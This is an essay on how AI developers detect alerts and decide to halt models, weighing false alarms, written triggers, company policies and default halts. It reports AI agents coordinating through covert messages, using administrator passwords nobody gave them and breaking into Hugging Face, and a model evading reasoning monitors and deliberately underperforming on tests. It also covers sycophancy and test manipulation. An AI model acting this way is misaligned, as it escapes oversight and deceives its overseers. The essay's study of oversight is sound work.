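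A developer can tolerate only so many false alarms, even to avoid a disaster. If it stopped its whole service for ten minutes after each of the monitor's 109 daily alerts, and no two stops overlapped, the service would be down for about 18 hours a day. Customers who rely on it would have to leave or build a way around the monitor, and either would make the monitor less useful.

A halt may hurt defenders more than attackers. Suppose a security team uses a model to find and repair 20 software flaws a day. A three-day halt would delay 60 repairs, while criminals with a downloaded open-weight model could keep working. Exempting approved security teams would help, as long as attackers could not take over their accounts. This argument is plausible, but it is not based on measured losses.

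Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though this slowed the company down somewhat. If such halts repeatedly turned out to be needless, managers would also find the next one harder to defend.

So far, halting once has not kept OpenAI from halting again. It paused some training in August 2026, and in September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A spokesperson told Mills that the company did not expect this to be the last such pause. But both pauses followed real incidents, so they do not show how long a company would stay willing to halt through a series of false alarms.

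### Reducing the damage from false alarms

Stating a probability has the best experimental support, from the road-salting study. People then know in advance that some warnings will be false, so a false alarm need not look like a mistake. But stating a low probability can make people less likely to act when they should. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between about 17% and 23%, students who were told it salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast.

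Someone who reads that an alert has an 8% chance of being real might dismiss it for the same reason. LeClerc suggests comparing the current risk of a rare danger with its usual risk. In the invented example, 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, so a flagged run is about 800 times as likely to be dangerous as an ordinary one. LeClerc warns that such a figure could make people too cautious if it appeared alone. An alert could give both numbers and recommend a specific action, such as pausing the run while somebody reads the last few steps.

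Screening alerts in stages keeps most false ones from reaching people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four successive automated layers before a human response: probes that read signals inside the model, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

A second check on each alert can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff. If it cleared 90% of the monitor's false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would receive about 18 alerts a day instead of 109, and 45% would be real. However, the monitor and the second check together would miss about 1.9 dangerous runs a day instead of one. The second check would also help less if it relied on the same clues as the monitor, since the two would then tend to make the same mistakes. Staff could read a random sample of the cleared alerts to see whether this is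 happening.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards takes little effort, and some evidence suggests it helps. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust. LeClerc cites research in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, while 35% described a warning that should not have been issued. An explanation could move people from the second view to the first, but their definition did not predict whether they took protective action.

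The explanation also has to arrive quickly. Hawaii took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones after its false missile alert, and the US weather service had no regular way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. An AI developer could quickly tell the on-call team, the affected customers and whoever raised the concern what caused each alert, and thank people whose warnings were reasonable but wrong.

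Brief, partial halts reduce the disruption from each false alarm. Pausing only the flagged runs would affect 109 of 100,000 runs a day, or about 0.1%, without interrupting other customers' work. OpenAI already does something like this for customers who build on its models. However, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, there is no general way to resume a conversation after the monitoring stops it, and stopping it does not undo what the agent has already done. A false alarm can therefore leave a customer with half-finished work to inspect and restart.

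In Dow's interviews, a few residents said they would not leave for the next hurricane because they worried about being able to return home, and people had come to see emergency managers partly as obstacles to getting back. Engineers may likewise halt more readily when they know they can restart easily. No experiment has tested this, but a developer could do so by adding a way to resume paused runs and comparing how often staff pause them before and after.

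## Which written triggers shorten the delay?

Written triggers probably shorten the delay most when they specify what a named person should do, why, and by when. Nobody has published a test of this on AI developers, so the evidence comes from experiments with emergency warnings, evacuations of a railway station, and research on how people keep to their plans.

### What a warning has to contain

In 2014, emergency alerts sent by US authorities to mobile phones were limited to 90 characters, or about 15 words. In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) compared alerts of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters about threats an hour away. They ran eight experiments, seven focus groups and 50 interviews in which people thought aloud as they read. They also surveyed people in Boulder, Colorado, about the alerts they had received during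 a severe flood.

The alerts had five elements. The examples here are invented.

| Element | Flood alert | Alert at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The county sheriff | The monitor for internal tests |
| Instruction | Walk uphill, away from the creek | Stop all runs of test A |
| Hazard | Fast water that can carry away cars | Agents are using administrator passwords that nobody gave them |
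| Place | Every house on Creek Road | Research cluster 4, including your own runs |
| Time | Leave before 6 p.m. | Stop the runs by 2:30 p.m. |

People who received the longest alerts understood the message best, were most likely to think the danger applied to them, and had the least intention of milling. Including the instruction and the hazard did more to reduce milling than including the other elements. *Milling and public warnings* reached the same conclusion about length, but largely the same researchers wrote it, so it is not independent support.

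Because the experiments recorded what people said they would do, they cannot show how many minutes a fuller alert saves. A 1,380-character alert takes about a minute to read, so it saves time overall if it replaces even one telephone call.

Short alerts also left people relying on what they already believed about a hazard. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff traced a hacking alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. A fuller alert could have stated what the test permitted and which of the agents' actions went beyond that.

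The Boulder survey is better evidence of behaviour because it studied a real flood. More than a quarter of the people who received an alert thought it was not meant for them. Those whose alert included a web link started checking the news and avoiding flooded areas sooner than those whose alert did not. How frightened people felt made no difference to how long they delayed. An alert that lists the engineer's own runs and links to the relevant logs should therefore work better than one that only sounds alarming.

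### Five evacuations of an underground station

In a study published in 1991, Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime evacuated Monument underground station in Newcastle upon Tyne five times, each time with a different warning, and measured how long real passengers took to respond. The times are in minutes and seconds from the start of the alarm.

| Warning | People on the concourse began to move | People at the bottom of the escalators began to move | Station empty |
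|---|---|---|---|
| Bell only | 8:15 | 9:00 | Not empty when the exercise ended at 14:47 |
| Bell and staff | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
| Bell and a brief announcement to leave | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
| Bell, staff and fuller instructions | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
| Bell, and an announcement of what had happened and where to go | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45 |

People on the concourse, who were near the exits, moved quickly after the brief announcement. People at the bottom of the escalators heard the same words but stayed there for more than six more minutes, presumably because nobody had told them which way to go. When the announcement explained the problem and gave directions, they moved within a minute.

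Proulx and Sime tried each warning only once, with different passengers, so the order of the three fastest evacuations could be due to chance. The difference between the bell alone and all the other warnings is much less likely to be due to chance. Like the bell, a red light on an engineer's dashboard shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then plan links a situation to an action. Someone with the goal "I will exercise more" might plan, "If it is 7 a.m. on a weekday, I will go for a run." The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 participants, in a 2006 meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. A 2024 review of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on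 the outcome. At the lower end, a typical person with a plan did better than about 61% of people without one.

These plans appear to work because people have already made the decision and only have to recognise the situation. An AI developer would hope that they shorten the deciding stage of a halt in the same way. But most of the experiments tested people who had chosen their own goals, such as eating better or taking medicine on time, whereas an on-call engineer follows a rule that somebody else wrote and may think it is a bad one.

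There is less evidence on groups, but it is encouraging. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) asked small groups to decide how much more to invest in a failing project. Some groups only had the goal of deciding well. Groups that also had an if-then plan to view the project as a neutral observer would were less likely to put in more money. However, the participants in these experiments had no job or product launch at stake.

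### The six parts of a trigger

A usable trigger needs a signal, a threshold, an action, a responsible person, a deadline and a condition for restarting. The familiar rule "Escalate concerning behaviour" includes almost none of these.

| Part | "Escalate concerning behaviour" | A precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Anything that worries somebody | An agent leaves a message for another agent outside an approved channel |
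| Threshold | None | One case that an engineer has confirmed in the logs |
| Action | Tell somebody | Stop every run of the same test |
| Responsible person | Unclear | The on-call security engineer |
| Deadline | None | 30 minutes after the alert |
| Restart condition | None | Somebody outside the test team accepts a written explanation of how the agents communicated, and a repeat test shows that they no longer can |

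The vague rule leaves staff to interpret the warning and then agree on a response, which are usually the slowest parts of a halt. With the precise rule, staff only have to check whether an agent left the message. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving such messages around 26 May 2026, so the precise rule would have stopped the tests six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Running a proposed trigger over several months of old logs and counting the halts it would have caused is a fairer test than checking it against a past incident, because it is easy to write a trigger that fits an incident that has already happened. Suppose a threshold of one message would have caused 20 two-hour halts, and a threshold of three messages in a day would have caused five. The lower threshold would have stopped testing for 40 hours and the higher one for 10. A manager can then decide whether catching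 a problem earlier is worth another 30 hours of stopped tests.

Restart conditions matter because a halt achieves little if staff restart the system without finding the cause, as OpenAI did on 7 July. OpenAI used a better method after an earlier problem with an internal model. Before redeploying the model, staff replayed situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything that got through to be low in severity. However, such a replay cannot show how the safeguards would handle a new problem.

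### What the developers' published policies specify

The three best-known safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. It requires the company to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with High capability, and also during development for a model with Critical capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders then decide.

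Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

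| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Capability tests and expert judgement | Assessments of its models and, for AI research, of the pace of progress | Early warning tests |
| Threshold | High or Critical, described in words | Described in words, with a numerical test for AI research | Critical capability levels, with an alert threshold before each |
| Action | Safeguards before release, or during development as well | Protections, research and published risk reports | A response plan, and a review of the safety case before release |
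| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | A company governance body |
| Deadline for a halt | None | None | None |
| Condition for continuing | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No general condition that the company must meet before continuing | Adequate safeguards |

The lack of deadlines matters less in these policies than it would for an engineer who receives an alert and may have minutes to act. The policies mostly govern releases and training plans, which companies decide over weeks. Their vague conditions for continuing are a bigger weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the framework left it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

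Anthropic's threshold for AI research uses a precise number but still leaves much to interpretation. The company considers the threshold met if AI has probably doubled the rate of AI progress. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. To attribute that doubling to AI, somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without its help.

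Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The policy allows a decision based on expectations, which gives the company more time to prepare.

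But the policy does not include a pause among the actions for this threshold. Anthropic plans to research stronger security, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish the findings. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model on 30 November, though this threshold did not require it to.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

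OpenAI's policy led to a halt in August 2026, before the company was sure that the danger was real. Under that policy, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

After a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level of ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the pause might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically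 because of its hacking ability.

"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model has reached a dangerous level. If the company slows down only when it is 90% sure of the danger, work continues. If it slows down unless the chance is below 5%, work stops. The two rules give opposite answers whenever the chance is between 5% and 90%. (The right figure depends on what a halt costs and how much harm it prevents.)

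The burden of proof also affects how hard a company looks for danger. If the company must halt a deployment only when danger is proven, it can carry on with poor tests. Requiring it to keep the work on hold until it has ruled the danger out gives the people who want to continue a reason to improve the tests, because poor ones prolong the halt.

The precaution with Astra turned out to be justified, as OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 recently published flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

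If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have delayed the stricter requirements by up to 25 days.

On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), staff had isolated it more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies, monitored its reasoning and required it to pass an alignment test before anyone in the company could use it. They also monitored all outside use in which the model operated tools, and at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities.

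Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Whether that refusal rate is high enough depends on the other safeguards. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts and no other safeguard stopped them, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI's policy did not specify a refusal rate in advance, so the company had to judge when its safeguards were good enough.

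The release also had a known weakness. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra after finding that it was otherwise less likely to break safety restrictions.

The same "cannot rule out" standard can become unworkable when no test could rule out the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to show confidently that its models had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, whereas OpenAI responded to its own uncertainty by pausing some work. A company that uses this standard should also decide in advance what it will do if the doubt never goes away.

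### The 30-minute rule and the new escalation triggers

Since August 2026, OpenAI has had a faster rule for alerts during training, testing and internal use. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

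This rule has a signal, an action, responsible teams and a deadline. On 19 July, it would have required staff to pause the tests about two hours before the agents exposed OpenAI's secrets, and five hours before responders began stopping them.

It might also have changed the decision of 27 June. Staff could not have called that alert false, because they had confirmed that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. But both alerts came from a different monitoring tool, and the new rule covers only the most serious alerts from the new system. "Expected to pause" also leaves more room for argument than "must pause".

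For less clear-cut cases, OpenAI announced on 26 August that it was developing escalation triggers based on severity, with a separate response for each level. The triggers would cover behaviour such as trying to bypass a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, and evading another company's security controls. For reinforcement learning, the company plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during training, and correcting it before the next run. It also plans to specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, and approve its return.

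Graded responses make small, early halts easier to order. But OpenAI has not published the levels, so outsiders cannot tell whether the May sighting of the message board would have led to an immediate halt or only to a note for the next training run.

Halts can also be carried out faster than before. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's safeguards as of 18 November. According to a Japanese news report on them, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If staff take the full 30 minutes to judge an alert, stopping the output takes only about 2% of the total time from alert to halt.

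### Dangers that nobody wrote down

A list of triggers covers only what its writers thought of. Before May 2026, few people would have written a rule about agents leaving notes for each other in a store of software packages. OpenAI observed that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

Rules about crossed boundaries cover unexpected events better than rules about particular dangers. The rule "Stop the run if an agent reaches any system outside its approved list" would have applied to the July incident without anyone having to predict how or why the agents would reach one. A developer can also limit how long a warning may go unexplained. For example, it could pause a test if nobody has explained an unexpected action within four hours, or hold a release if two expert testers object and nobody has found the cause within two days. The second rule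 would probably have held back the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Broad rules like these will cause more false alarms, so they work best with small actions, such as pausing one run.

Anthropic has largely given up on specifying its tests in advance because, according to its policy, it cannot yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for strong arguments that a model is safe. This approach can accommodate a danger that nobody foresaw, but people have to argue about every case, which takes time.

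### Gaming the measure

People can also manipulate what a trigger measures. If a rollback depends on the share of answers that customers mark as unsatisfactory, a product team can lower that share by making the feedback button harder to find. The team may do this only to tidy the page, and disable the trigger without noticing.

A model might do something similar. When testers told it to, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. If a model chose to do this on its own, a low score would no longer show that it was below a threshold. Anthropic likewise warns in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

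Using several signals makes the figures harder to manipulate, especially if somebody outside the product team controls how staff measure them. A developer can also check the measurement by planting known faults and seeing whether the trigger responds. The risk of manipulation is not a reason to prefer a vague rule, because somebody who wants to get around "escalate concerning behaviour" only has to argue that the behaviour is not concerning.

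### When a company rewrites its own thresholds

The most serious objection is that a company can change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. AI developers have changed theirs often.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the interval between some tests from three months to six, after finishing one set three days late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks its framework tracks |
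| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards has to stop |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds |

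Some of these changes had reasons other than escaping a rule. Anthropic extended the testing interval because rushing made the tests worse, which is a reasonable argument. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, although Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, so some of it was probably out of date.

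Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is the hardest change to reconcile with the purpose of a trigger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the earlier policy matched capability levels with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up.

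In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses influence over safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite argued that the policy had always allowed for such a revision, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, and it used that freedom in August and November 2026. But a company in this position has to decide afresh each time, under whatever commercial pressure it faces at that moment, which a trigger is supposed to prevent.

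Developers could make their rules harder to weaken at the last moment by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change, or only after a waiting period of several months. Tighter thresholds could apply immediately. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a process for approving updates.

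A written rule has some value even if the company later drops it, because people can see the change. People could report the end of Anthropic's commitment to pause only because the company had written it down.

A trigger can also fail if the people it depends on move to other work, even if its text stays the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A trigger should name a position that somebody always fills, and a substitute for when that person does not answer.

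## Who should be able to halt, and what should happen if nobody answers?

Any qualified person on duty should probably be able to halt an AI system, and the system should stop by itself if nobody deals with a serious alert within a few minutes. This works best when a stop is easy to reverse, as it is for most internal tests. Executives and outside authorities are usually too slow for the first hours of an emergency, but they are better suited to deciding whether a system can restart. If a sudden stop could hurt people, the system needs a safer fallback than a complete shutdown.

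| Who or what stops the system | Usual speed | Most likely mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive or committee | Minutes to days | Waiting for agreement, or giving revenue too much weight | Case histories |
| Any qualified worker | Seconds to minutes | Keeping quiet | Fieldwork and interviews in other industries |
| An automatic rule | Under a second to minutes | Stopping for something harmless, or missing a danger it does not measure | Timed incidents |
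| An outside authority | Days to months | Acting late on incomplete information | A few cases |

### Executives and committees

An executive can decide quickly once somebody has explained the problem. The sheriff at Oroville decided in 20 minutes, but only after 90 minutes in which nobody had told him about the geologists' fears. Executives also know about contracts and products that an on-call engineer may not, so they are well placed to order halts that are not urgent.

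Halting a system takes longer if several people must agree. Suppose a halt needs all five members of a committee, and each has an 80% chance of answering within half an hour at night. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five answer in time is only 33% (0.8⁵). If any one member can order the halt, the chance that at least one answers in time is 99.97%. But letting any member halt the system also causes more needless halts. If each member would wrongly halt it for 5% of harmless alerts, and they judge independently, at least one would do so for 23% of those alerts.

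Executives can also build a delay into ordinary work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The wait gives staff time to find faults. But if the work starts automatically when the wait ends, it will start even if nobody has looked for faults. Requiring a named person to approve the start would prevent this.

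### Letting any worker stop the line

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, usually in less than a minute, and then stops unless the leader has pulled the cord again to cancel the alarm.

Workers use the cord often. A 1992 Harvard Business School case by Kazuhiro Mishina, on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that a typical worker pulled it nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. A comparison from the 2000s, often repeated in management writing, counted 2,000 pulls a week at the same plant and two a week at a Ford truck plant in Michigan. The two Toyota figures are hard to reconcile, because thousands of workers each pulling the cord a dozen times a shift would far exceed 2,000 pulls a week. Both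 suggest that pulling it was routine.

Giving people the authority to halt does not guarantee that they will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop a job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test of the well gave contradictory readings, with high pressure in one pipe and none in another. The crew discussed the readings, accepted an explanation that investigators later rejected, and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

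Fear deters some people from stopping work. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, quotes a practitioner who lists among the reasons being new to the crew, intimidation, and pressure from colleagues who have always done the job that way. The University of Delaware's *Stopping Work Safety Talk* adds fear of punishment, of slowing the work down, and of seeming scared or a "snitch". These lists come from experience and advice, and neither shows how common each reason is.

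For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They found that whether workers stopped a job depended on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as on their own willingness.

In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) report a three-month study of a water company. One of the researchers went out with six pipe repair crews to observe their work directly instead of relying on what they remembered. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat stopping as a choice about how best to get the job done, and did not think of it as a decision about safety. Written procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but seldom led them to do it, because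 the next crew would have met the same obstacle.

This was one company, and its crews could send a difficult job elsewhere. An AI developer could give its engineers a similar option by letting them move a suspicious test to a better isolated environment or switch customers to an earlier version of a model. The engineers would then change how the work gets done instead of abandoning it.

Havinga and colleagues also point out that policies allowing workers to stop unsafe work often end up requiring them to stop it. Managers can then blame a worker who kept going before an accident. An engineer who expects blame for failing to halt a deployment may halt sooner, but also has a reason to hide a warning they missed.

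### Automatic stops

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to interpret the fall or agree to act. Trading in US shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% and 13% pauses do not apply near the end of the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, though nobody can know how prices would have moved without it.

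China's version shows that a poorly chosen limit can make things worse, because people who see a halt coming may speed up what it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading pause at a 5% fall and a closure for the day at 7%. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, they reached the 7% limit in about two minutes, probably in part because traders rushed to sell before the market closed. Regulators suspended the system the same day.

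Software companies use automatic rollback in a similar way. They install an update on a few machines, compare its errors with the old version's, and restore the old version automatically if the errors exceed a limit. Two well-documented failures show how much damage this could prevent.

| | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Share trading | Security software |
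| First sign | Automatic emails from 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before trading opened | Computers crashing soon after the update at 04:09 UTC |
| Time from start of harm to halt | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Harm | More than $460 million lost | About 8.5 million computers affected |

Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending millions of unwanted orders, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff did not treat such emails as alerts. The account where the trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not set its system to stop trading when the account exceeded that limit.

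Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. A rollback helps only if people have correctly identified what to undo. Cutting Knight's connection to the market would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find the cause.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update fairly quickly, but many of the computers that had crashed could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited, it would have affected about 85,000. Waiting for error reports is also unreliable, because a crashed computer may not send one. It is safer to expand a release only when enough of the first computers report that they are working.

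Automatic stops are suited to dangers that software can measure, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network. They would have been little use against GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it.

### Outside authorities

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a driverless car company by changing its permit. Potter describes a recent case in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the first incident, and the order became public on 17 November.

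The delay is much longer if counted from the first sign of the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it reported more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, and it later resumed the rides. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the latest incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

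The DMV therefore added a restart condition that somebody other than Waymo controls, which Waymo's own pause had lacked. Waymo must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami, Austin and two areas in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo told Paoletto that it wanted to evaluate its performance (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). An official finding of danger in one state probably also makes it hard for a company to justify running similar cars in another.

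Both halts could reduce safety. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers, and nobody was hurt in the two November incidents. If its freeway passengers switch to ordinary cars, more of them may be injured. But the 82% figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, not just those on freeways, and is little help in estimating the risk to people working in a closed lane.

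An outside authority also depends on what a company discloses. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed.

No US agency has a comparable permit system for training AI models. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the government's existing powers were not designed for frontier AI, may be legally questionable and give the affected company no due process.

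Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to give the government the power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported an earlier version of the proposal in June. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he now thinks the government should be able to block the commercial release and internal training or use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei argues that voluntary rules are not enough because one company that ignores them can endanger everyone.

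OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on the same day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the proposal specified no government role or means of enforcement.

Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier essay on slowing down in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, partly because Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to influence. Giving a government agency the power to halt answers part of this objection. But a leading company can still gain from rules it helped write, so others should check where the thresholds are set.

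The default matters for governments too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that requires a federal agency to evaluate models before release. The agency could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by not finishing evaluations on time. Making releases wait for the evaluation would protect the public better and give companies a strong reason to support proper funding for the agency, but a slow agency could then hold back useful products indefinitely.

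A six-day response would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which took about three days. An emergency order that expires unless officials justify it at a hearing could be faster while still giving the company a chance to reply. Even so, outside authorities seem more useful for controlling restarts and stopping companies that refuse to stop than for the first response to an alert.

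### How a default halt works

Under a default halt, the system stops unless an authorised person decides in time that it may continue. Toyota's cord works this way once a worker has pulled it. Trains have used the idea for over a century, with brakes that come on if the driver stops holding down a pedal or handle.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes close to a default halt, but somebody still has to answer the alert and order the pause. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that it aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection. The company was also building a system that ends evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short, unspecified period.

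A default halt matters mainly because it stops the deployment while people look for confirmation. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and staff need until 7 a.m. to work out whether it is real, a default halt after 15 minutes stops the deployment at 2:15 rather than leaving it running until 7.

| | System runs unless somebody stops it | System stops at 2:15 unless somebody lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
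| The danger is real | 5 hours of harm | 15 minutes of harm |
| The alert is false | No interruption | 4 hours 45 minutes of needless stoppage |

Staff do the same milling whether the system is running or halted. While it runs, customers or outsiders bear the risk, whereas a halt makes the developer pay for the downtime. That is often the smaller loss, as the earlier comparison of checking first and halting first showed.

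A default halt also shifts the burden of proof, as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard did for Astra. It gives the people who need the system a reason to answer the alert quickly and find out what happened.

Defaults can strongly affect what people do. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of about 0.68 standard deviations. Many of the studies were about consumer choices and other personal decisions, so they are weak evidence of how a team of engineers would respond to a default.

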